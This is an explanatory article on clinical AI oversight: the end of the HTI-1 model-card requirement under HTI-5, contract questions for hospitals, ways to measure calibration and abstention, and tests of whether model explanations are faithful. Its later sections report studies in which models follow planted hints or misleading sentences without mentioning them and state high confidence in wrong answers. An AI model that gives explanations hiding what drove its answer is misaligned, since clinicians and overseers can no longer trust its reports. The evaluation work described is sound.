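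Epic, a large American supplier of medical record software, reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning model. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The study defined sepsis differently from Epic, which probably explains part of the gap, so a buyer would also need to know which definition each figure uses.

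### The 31 source attributes of HTI-1

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The office could therefore affect most US hospitals and physicians' offices by changing its certification requirements for developers.

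It did so in December 2023 with HTI-1. Healthcare Dive reported that an official announcing the rule mentioned LLMs among the developments that had prompted it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives 31 December 2024 as the deadline for developers to supply the source attributes in plain language, on screen or through a link. Developers also had to look for and reduce risks in each tool, including risks to safety, fairness and privacy.

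HTI-1 did not require external validation, but if a developer had no validation results, the software had to indicate that the information was unavailable. This still helped buyers, who would otherwise have to guess whether the developer had left out its results or never done the test.

The rule covered "predictive decision support interventions". The definition, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), includes technology that learns relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support decisions. An LLM that suggests diagnoses fits this description. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* predicted that LLMs would count if a developer of certified software supplied them for decision-making.

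The office first proposed to cover every predictive tool that certified software enabled or connected to. Commenters objected that this was too broad, and the final rule covered only tools that the developer supplied as part of its certified product, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains. Another company's tool could therefore draw on data from the record software and display its answers there without being covered.

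The rule also did not cover a doctor's use of a public chatbot in a browser. A health record company that built an LLM into its certified product to suggest treatments had to supply the 31 attributes, but nobody had to supply any of them when a doctor asked the same model the same question on its maker's website. Hospitals therefore had the least information about this kind of use, which was also the hardest for them to supervise.

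### The HTI-5 rule and the end of the requirement

On 29 December 2025, the office proposed dropping the source attributes, which developers had been subject to for just under a year. It released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) confirms that the model card requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

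HTI-5 removes the requirements to display source attributes for predictive tools and keep them up to date, along with the risk management requirements (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The department estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, a figure that covers more than model cards because the rule also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven.

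The office gave four main reasons in its proposal:

- Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and no public evidence showed that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened it.
- The expected benefits had not appeared, and no published research showed that the attributes had helped organisations evaluate or use AI.
- Technology companies outside the certification programme sold similar products without the same duties.
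- Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, disputed all four in the California Department of Justice's letter. Providers had told his investigators that they needed understandable information from vendors. He argued that if some found the cards hard to use, the office should improve them. He also rejected the idea that certified developers should disclose less because their competitors disclose little.

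As evidence of demand, Bonta cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and others. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. This is fairly weak evidence, since people who join such a coalition are likely to care about transparency, and people who call information important may not use it.

Michael Craige makes a better objection in The Regulatory Review, where he argues that the attributes were mainly for the staff who buy, audit and govern software, who could use a standard format to compare vendors. Without that format, each hospital has to work out its own questions about each algorithm. On this view, it matters little that doctors on a ward did not open the cards. The office's first reason did mention administrators, but a purchasing committee might easily read a card without leaving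 a public record, and a year was a short time to produce published research.

A large majority of commenters opposed the removal, and some made the same point about hospital committees. Nonalgorithmic reports that the office acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement. The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. According to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), the office had not seen benefits that justified the cost, and it noted that the requirements affected relatively few developers.

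The office had also proposed to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after providers complained that they would have to verify the features themselves. Small and rural providers were particularly worried because they have little power to negotiate contracts. Much the same argument could be made for keeping model cards. A missing card is arguably less serious than a missing security feature, because it only makes a tool harder to assess and doesn't put every patient's records at risk, but the burden on a small hospital is similar.

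Referring the matter to other regulators also leaves gaps. Many decision tools fall outside the FDA's device rules, although a developer that wants to stay outside them has some incentive to let doctors review the basis for the tool's recommendations. Manufacturers of tools that do count as devices file public summaries to obtain clearance. Most of the summaries covered by a 2025 analysis, cited in The Regulatory Review, lacked details of the study design, the number of cases or the patients' demographics.

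Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination, requires providers such as hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. The source attributes would have given a hospital much of that information. From 28 December, the hospital will still have this duty but will have to get the information from the vendor on its own.

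### What developers disclose voluntarily

General measurements of transparency suggest that hospitals can't count on developers to volunteer the missing information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a study by academic researchers, scored major AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about their main models. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release.

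Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new questions and new companies in 2025. The index measures disclosure in general, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe for medicine. But poor disclosure about training data affects hospitals directly, and a seller that builds on one of these models cannot pass on information the developer never gave it.

Even when a model has a card, the card may be incomplete. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often neglected the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. A hospital would probably want the limitations and evaluation sections first.

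CHAI offers a voluntary model card for health care, which it compares to a nutrition label. The card covers uses and directions, warnings, the data and type of model, and results for usefulness, fairness and safety. In 2025 CHAI introduced it in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, according to the California Department of Justice. A common form saves hospitals the work of inventing one and makes vendors easier to compare. However, the developer fills in the card, and adoption by 36 systems is not evidence that the entries are accurate or that they led to better purchases.

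Developers of general-purpose LLMs publish system cards, which describe a model and its safeguards at release. Much of a system card usually covers misuse and other general dangers, but OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 also has a section on health. It reports results on HealthBench, a test in which software grades a model's replies in 5,000 medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. On the harder conversations, GPT-5's reasoning version scored 46.2%, compared with 31.6% for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

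The score helps in choosing between two OpenAI models, but it is a share of the available points, so it does not mean that 54% of the answers were wrong. It is also of little use for predicting how the model will summarise a hospital's discharge notes or deal with its Spanish-speaking patients. The card describes the training data only in broad terms, as public internet text, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. A seller's own card would have to add the seller's instructions to the model, the records it connects to the model, and tests of the finished product.

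### Questions to put into a contract

Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require them again with every update. Large health systems can probably insist on this. A small hospital may have more success buying jointly with others or asking for a completed CHAI card, which a vendor may already have prepared for another customer.

If a vendor won't answer every question, the hospital should prioritize those it can't answer itself. Testing the tool on its own cases can partly make up for missing information about training data, but not for an undisclosed change of model. The following questions cover the main points, and the contract should make the answers binding.

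1. **Which model and version does the tool use, and who makes it?** If another company makes the model, the seller should pass on that company's documentation and warnings.
2. **What did the developer train it on?** The answer should include the date on which the text ends, any patient records used, and the countries and groups they came from.
3. **What is the tool for, and which uses does the seller advise against?** A clear answer also helps to establish who is responsible if staff use the tool for something else.
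4. **Who tested it, where, and on which patients?** The hospital should ask for the full report, the number of cases, and the languages and age groups covered. "Nobody outside the company" is an acceptable answer if it leads to a local trial before purchase.
5. **How often is it wrong at each task, and what counts as an error?** The seller should give separate results for important patient groups and for the most dangerous mistakes, such as leaving out an allergy.
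6. **Does it use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability?** An American hospital needs this for Section 1557. An LLM that reads whole records will usually see most of these characteristics, even if nobody chose them as inputs.
7. **What can change without the hospital's agreement?** The contract could require 30 days' notice of a new model or new instructions, access to both versions for testing, and the right to keep the old one if the new one does worse.
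8. **Who monitors the tool after launch?** Once HTI-5 takes effect, no certification rule will require the developer to do so. The contract should state what each side measures, how often, and how soon the seller must report a fault found at another hospital.
9. **Can the hospital keep and share a record of the outputs and staff corrections?** In a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments, the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. The public knows this because the government kept records and a lawsuit brought them out.
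10. **How does the seller make money from the tool's decisions?** Vendors in the same pilot receive part of the savings from denied requests, which a hospital would want to know before relying on their software.
11. **What happens if an answer turns out to be false?** The hospital should be able to suspend the tool at once and leave the contract without a penalty.

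## Testing whether a model's stated confidence can be believed

A seller can report how often its tool is wrong, but a doctor also needs to know which answers are doubtful. An LLM's tone is a poor guide to this. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a test of older models, found that they presented 88.4% of their most serious errors with high confidence. When the tone doesn't vary, users can't use it to tell which answers to trust less. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help, because it appears with every answer.

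One remedy is to attach a confidence value to each answer and send low-confidence cases to a clinician. This works only if the value is related to the chance that the answer is right, which a hospital can test.

### Confidence calibration and its formula

Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

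The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and Σ means adding up the results for all the bins.

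Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the answers:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

The model's confidence is therefore off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Its error rate is a separate figure, 37.5% (75 wrong answers out of 200). ECE does not show the direction of the gap, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one.

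### Why a calibrated model can be useless

A model that states 75% confidence in every answer and is right 75% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But because every answer has the same score, the scores can't help a doctor decide which ones to double-check.

A hospital therefore also needs to test discrimination, which is how well the confidence values separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUROC, which was also used to test Epic's sepsis model. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always gives 75% scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

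Some real models come close to this. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested Jais, a small model adapted for Arabic, on medical exam questions. After a statistical correction, its ECE was only 0.042 in each language, which a buyer who saw no other measure would have thought a good result. But its AUROC was 0.58 in Arabic and 0.60 in English. The correction had moved nearly all its Arabic confidence values to around 27% or 33%, close to the 31% of questions the model got right.

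Good discrimination isn't enough either. A model that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but would badly mislead a doctor who took the numbers at face value.

### Asking the model for a number

The simplest way to get a confidence value is to ask the model for one. This works with any chatbot, and the user can read the result directly.

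In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical education. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered every question with an explanation. The researchers then showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

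| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but the fifth best calibrated, so accuracy is not a reliable guide to calibration. Calibration also varied by specialty. The average expected calibration error was 0.041 for skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. This difference is probably less exact than it looks, because with 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error by chance.

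An ECE of 0.10 doesn't necessarily mean at least one confidently wrong recommendation in every ten decisions, though Boie and colleagues suggest it does. A model that gave 80% confidence and was right 90% of the time would have the same ECE. They are right to warn that models may use the scale differently. Their prompt asked for a degree of certainty, which a model might not treat as a probability of being correct.

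Newer models are not necessarily better calibrated. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in September 2026. On 1,373 exam-style questions, its average confidence was 97.3% and its accuracy 82.7%, with an ECE of 0.146. That ECE is worse than any in the table, although the questions were different and a fifth of them had no correct answer among the ordinary options. On 915 difficult diagnostic cases, the ECE was 0.084. The model's confidence separated correct from incorrect answers reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.80 on the exam questions and 0.77 on the diagnostic cases.

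Models can also be overconfident outside medicine. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that on general questions, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated.

Stated confidence seems to be least useful for images. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three cheap or mid-priced models on diagnosing 318 skin cases. Each model's average confidence in its first-choice diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, and its confidence hardly changed when dermatologists were unsure about a case (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18). A hospital that referred only low-confidence cases would therefore miss many of the hard ones. An older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did even worse on children's wrist X-rays, giving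 a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images, according to *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*.

If a hospital asks a model for words such as "likely" instead of numbers, doctors may misread its confidence. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) found that LLMs often use "possible" with much less uncertainty than people attach to the word. A doctor may therefore think a diagnosis described as "possible" is more doubtful than the model's own signals suggest.

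### Reading the token probabilities

If a question has lettered options, software can read the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token and take the highest as the model's confidence. This needs only one run but requires access to the probabilities, which some companies withhold. For this reason, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study, *Knowing When to Abstain*.

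A token probability also measures how likely a piece of text is to come next, not whether the answer is true. In a free-text reply, a model might split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" and appear unsure, although both mean the same thing. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) adds that token probabilities become less reliable after training on human preferences, which most chatbots undergo.

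The evidence is mixed on whether token probabilities are more reliable than a model's stated confidence. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared the two on 2,487 American exam questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, for which lower is better. Token probabilities scored better for every model, though the difference was small for GPT-4o, at 0.09 versus 0.10 for stated confidence.

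By contrast, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that stated confidence was more reliable than token probabilities for GPT-6 Sol with its reasoning turned off. On the diagnostic cases, token probabilities had a higher ECE (0.184 against 0.097) and a lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.73). They treat this result as exploratory because OpenAI returned incomplete lists of probabilities. A hospital probably shouldn't assume that a model's internal probabilities are more reliable than its stated confidence.

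Temperature scaling can correct overconfident probabilities. It divides the model's raw log-scores by one number, chosen using questions with known answers, to make the probabilities less extreme. Mariya found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave more than 99% probability to its answers on 68.9% of the English questions, but got only 65.6% of those right. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.39 to 0.07. However, it barely changes how answers rank by confidence, so it can't fix poor discrimination.

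### Comparing repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If a model diagnoses pneumonia, then heart failure, then a blood clot, it is presumably less reliable on that case than if it diagnoses pneumonia every time.

Semantic entropy measures this disagreement by meaning instead of wording. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes the procedure for questions about medical images:

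1. The software asks the model the question 15 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as one.
3. The software calculates the entropy from the share of answers in each group.
4. If the entropy is above a chosen limit, the system withholds the answer.

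The formula is H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. H is 0 if all 15 answers agree, 0.72 if they split 12 to 3, and 1.58 if they split evenly among three diagnoses. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) applies the same idea to lists of possible diagnoses and flags high-entropy cases for further review before the user sees them.

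Semantic entropy doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) compared several methods on clinical questions and found semantic entropy the strongest overall, even for small models. But generating the 15 answers it uses takes roughly 15 times as much computation as generating one, and a user may have to wait for them.

A more serious problem is that a model can repeat the same mistake. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five answers are wrong in the same way, so the entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. The same problem occurs with medical images. In one test in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same answer each time a question was repeated, so its confidence was 100%, but its accuracy was 80% and its AUROC was 0.5. Repeating a question can reveal random errors, but it does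 little to catch errors the model learned in training.

### Using conformal prediction to produce a set of answers

Conformal prediction gives the doctor a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It usually starts from token probabilities and works as follows:

1. The hospital runs the model on questions with known answers. For each question, it subtracts the probability of the right option from 1, so a high score means the model gave the truth little probability.
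2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest. With 99 questions and a 90% target, it takes the 90th score as its limit. Suppose this is 0.85.
3. For each new question, it includes every option whose score is no higher than the limit. Here, that means every option with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives pneumonia 60%, a blood clot in the lung 25%, heart failure 10% and pleurisy 5%, the doctor sees only pneumonia and the blood clot. As long as the new questions resemble the earlier ones, at least 90% of such sets will contain the right answer on average, even if the model is badly calibrated.

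Mariya found that this guarantee held to within 0.6 percentage points in all 24 settings tested. But for an inaccurate model, it holds because the sets are large. At the 90% target, Qwen's sets for English questions contained an average of 2.5 of the four options. Sets containing every option, which don't help a doctor choose an answer, made up a quarter of Qwen's sets in English and two-thirds of Jais's in Arabic.

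The guarantee also holds only on average. Qwen's sets contained the right answer for 81% of English microbiology questions, well below the 90% target. When a set contained only one option, which is when a doctor would be most inclined to accept the answer, that option was right 87% of the time. The basic method also needs a fixed list of options, which a doctor's question to a chatbot usually doesn't have.

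### Whether models decline questions they cannot answer

A model could also decline to answer. Griot and colleagues (2025) built MetaMedQA to test whether LLMs recognise what they do not know. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the test mixes ordinary exam questions with unanswerable and fictional ones, and adds "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" to the options. Of its 1,373 questions, 162 have "I don't know" as the correct answer, including 100 about an organ that does not exist.

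GPT-4o answered 73.3% of all the questions correctly, but it chose "I don't know" for only 3.7% of those 162. When the instructions warned that some questions might be unanswerable, it chose "I don't know" for 44.4% to 51.8% of them.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho repeated the test with GPT-6 Sol without such a warning. The model was much better at ordinary questions, but it chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the unanswerable ones. For the fictional organ, it chose one of the made-up medical answers 63 times out of 100 and "None of the above", which is arguably a sensible reply, 28 times.

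GPT-5.5 did far better in *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, a May 2026 reanalysis of MetaMedQA, choosing "I don't know" for 56.2% of the unanswerable questions. That study also asked the models to judge whether they needed more information, which may have acted as a hint. Even GPT-4.1-nano, a much weaker model, reached 25.9% there, three times GPT-6 Sol's rate. The instructions therefore seem to matter at least as much as the model.

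This suggests that a hospital can make an easy improvement by telling the model that a question may be unanswerable and giving it an explicit way to decline. Machcha and colleagues found that adding an option to abstain generally made models less certain and more likely to abstain. The option had much more effect than removing key details from the question, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. The hospital should also check how many answerable questions the model then declines.

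Stated confidence can still be useful when a model answers a question it should have declined. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer in 500 exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." GPT-5 chose this option in only 19.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, but it gave a wrong answer with high confidence (above 80%) in 18.6% of cases, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. A confidence cut-off would therefore have stopped more of GPT-5's wrong answers than GPT-4o's. The test is a little unfair to both models, because the questions still contained all their information and lacked only the right answer.

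### Setting a cut-off and counting its cost

A system with a confidence cut-off shows an answer only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise abstains or refers the case to a clinician. If the confidence values are well calibrated, the hospital can calculate the cut-off by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the harm of a referral. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a referral, answering is better when the chance of error is below 1/k, so the cut-off is 1 − 1/k. This is 90% if a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as a referral, and 98% if fifty times.

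GPT-6 Sol's confidence values are too poorly calibrated for this. On the MetaMedQA questions, its answers with 80% to 90% confidence were right only 41.1% of the time. With a model like this, the hospital should find the cut-off by experiment:

1. It collects cases of its own with known answers, and records the model's answer and confidence for each.
2. For each possible cut-off, it calculates the share of cases answered and the error rate among them.
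3. It decides what error rate it can accept for this task and picks the lowest cut-off that achieves it.
4. It checks that cut-off on new cases, because a cut-off usually looks better on the cases used to choose it.

The number of cases matters because, even if 100 accepted answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. The hospital should also check important groups separately, since a confidence cut-off that works for skin conditions may fail in preventive medicine.

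Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's results for GPT-6 Sol on the 915 diagnostic cases show the downside of using a cut-off. The table scales these results to 1,000 cases.

| Cut-off | Cases answered | Wrong answers shown | Cases withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 176 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 992 | 169 | 8 | 1 |
| 80% | 871 | 114 | 129 | 67 |
| 90% | 711 | 63 | 289 | 176 |

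A 90% cut-off removes almost two-thirds of the wrong answers, but clinicians must handle 289 cases without the model's help, and it would have been right in 176 of them. Raising the cut-off from 80% to 90% withholds another 51 wrong answers and 109 right ones. That may be worthwhile for diagnosing chest pain but not for sorting routine letters. The 63 remaining errors may be hard to catch because each has a stated confidence of at least 90%.

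The same cut-off can be much less effective on other questions. On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol answered 93.2% of the questions with a 90% cut-off, and its error rate was 14.1%. To lower the error rate to about 6%, the hospital would have to withhold nearly half the answers.

Better calibration does not necessarily let a model answer more questions at the same accuracy. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to listed options instead of writing text. Its ECE on MetaMedQA was 0.063, less than half of GPT-6 Sol's, but when each model answered about half the questions, both were right about 94% of the time. On the diagnostic cases, about a quarter of the answers to which Jev assigned a probability of at least 90% were wrong.

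Having a model answer only when its confidence is above a cut-off can do little to make a weak model reliable. Mariya found that Qwen's error rate on English questions fell from 43.9% to 9.8% when it answered only the fifth of them it was most confident about. For Jais in Arabic, the same restriction reduced the error rate only from 69.2% to 54.3%.

Nearly all these figures come from multiple-choice tests, and a model may do much worse without a list of answers to choose from. On the diagnostic benchmark that supplied the 915 cases, OpenAI's older model o1 was right 61.9% of the time with options and 31.1% without them. A hospital should therefore set its cut-off using questions in the form its staff will ask.

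## Checking whether a model's explanation is true and useful

A confidence cut-off still lets some wrong answers through, and a doctor who receives one will probably read the explanation. But an LLM can write reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Before relying on these explanations, a hospital needs to know whether they reflect what determined the answer, whether they are medically correct, and whether they help doctors decide.

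An explanation can be faithful to how the model reached its answer, medically correct, or useful to doctors without being all three. Suppose a model recommends sending a patient with chest pain home and cites a normal electrocardiogram and normal blood tests, which are good medical reasons. If removing an old note that mentions anxiety would have changed the recommendation to admission, the explanation is unfaithful because it omits the note's effect. Another model might base its answer on the patient being a 45-year-old woman, with the explanation that women of that age don't have heart attacks. That explanation is faithful but medically wrong. A faithful and correct explanation can still be useless if doctors accept the answer regardless of the explanation.

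### How to test whether an explanation is faithful

Nobody can compare an explanation with the model's calculations directly, but anyone can change the question and see what happens to the answer. This is a counterfactual test, and a hospital can run it on a commercial model without access to its internal workings:

1. Staff choose a detail that should not affect the answer, such as the patient's insurance.
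2. They write two versions of each case that differ only in that detail.
3. They submit both versions and compare the answers. They also submit one version twice, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
4. Where the two versions produce different answers, they count how many explanations mention the detail.

In a hypothetical test, a hospital does this with 200 chest pain cases, describing the patient as insured in one version and uninsured in the other. The model's recommendation differs in 30 cases. In 25 of these, it recommends admitting the insured patient and discharging the uninsured one, and in the other five it does the reverse. When staff submit identical cases twice, the recommendation differs in 10 of the 200, so about 10 of the 30 differences are probably due to chance and about 20 to insurance. Only three of the 30 pairs of explanations mention insurance. Even if all three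 are among the 20 cases where insurance changed the recommendation, the explanations omit the deciding detail in about 85% of those cases.

The 170 cases with unchanged recommendations can't show whether the model discloses such influences, because an explanation need not mention a detail that made no difference.

Staff can also delete something the explanation cites. If a model cites a raised blood marker of heart damage and gives the same answer without it, the marker may have been irrelevant. However, an abnormal electrocardiogram might have been enough by itself to produce that answer, so staff should also try deleting both.

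Staff can also ask the model which realistic change to the case would make a different answer more appropriate, then make that change and see whether the model's answer changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats naming such a change as a separate ability from giving faithful reasons.

### What these tests have found on medical questions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, applied the method to each piece of information in 30 patient cases from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A second LLM listed the pieces of information and rewrote each case with one piece removed. The researchers collected 50 responses to each version and estimated two numbers for each piece:

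- **Effect:** how far the model's answers shift when the piece is missing. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p′ log(p′/p), where p is the probability of an answer to the original case and p′ its probability without the piece.
- **Mention rate:** how often the explanations present the piece as a reason.

If removing a detail from a two-option question reduced the probability of one option from 90% to 50%, the effect would be 0.51 (using natural logarithms). If the probability fell only to 80%, the effect would be 0.04. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mention rates. It is 1 if mention rates rise exactly in line with effects, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

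GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. Surprisingly, the weakest model did best, but 30 cases are too few to rank the three. The 90% interval for GPT-4o, for example, ran from 0.05 to 0.65.

In one case, the model had to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's choice more than any other information, with an effect of 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. These explanations would have led a doctor checking the recommendation to the wrong part of the record.

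In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. When they added a hint that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. Mentioning the hint didn't make Claude less likely to follow it, but it would have given a reader some warning.

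In another experiment, each step of the explanation had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time, which changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that blanking corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, which they take as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. This evidence seems weak, because each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct and blanking lowered average accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points.

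A hint that names the correct option is artificial, but something similar can happen in a hospital when staff copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions. The sentence either gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong option or asserted that the option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, the study also checked whether the model's output mentioned the added sentence.

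| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Answer mentioned the evidence | Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | Answer mentioned the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 90% | 73% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 46% | 62% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 48% | 49% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled every model more than the false evidence did, and the models mentioned it less in their answers. It raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points when attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when attributed to the patient.

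These are reasoning models, which write a long text called a reasoning trace before they answer. The traces of the two open models mentioned the misleading sentence 81% to 98% of the time. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so doctors usually see only the answer and any reasons given with it, where omissions are most common.

### Why one test is not enough

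An explanation can omit an influence and still be accurate about everything it includes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's results, GPT-5.4 had chosen the wrong option in only 2% of the cases where it failed to mention the false evidence, so the evidence usually had not misled it. It had chosen the wrong option in 61% of the cases where it failed to mention the bare assertion. A hospital should therefore count omissions only where the answer changed, since those omissions matter to a doctor even if every stated reason is true.

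Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinically relevant details, such as a patient's age, the severity of an illness or whether a symptom was present. In the 11 open models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these changes affected neither the reasoning text nor the answer. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and recommended the same drug.

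That figure overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so leaving it unchanged was usually reasonable. A model may also take account of a new detail without mentioning it. Most of the open models were small and fairly old.

In a stronger test, the researchers deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning text and had the model continue from there. Across all 14 models, including three commercial ones, the median change in accuracy was about zero. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't determine the answer. They don't claim it is false, and a doctor might still find it useful as a list of points to check.

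The resampling experiment by Linzmayer and Elhadad suggests that a model's reasoning text can affect its answer, and can carry the influence of a misleading sentence it never mentions. They took 40 traces in which the smallest model had reached the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace short, attached the fragment to the original question with that sentence removed, and had the model finish. For traces influenced by false evidence, about a third of the text was typically enough to give the model an even chance of reaching the wrong option.

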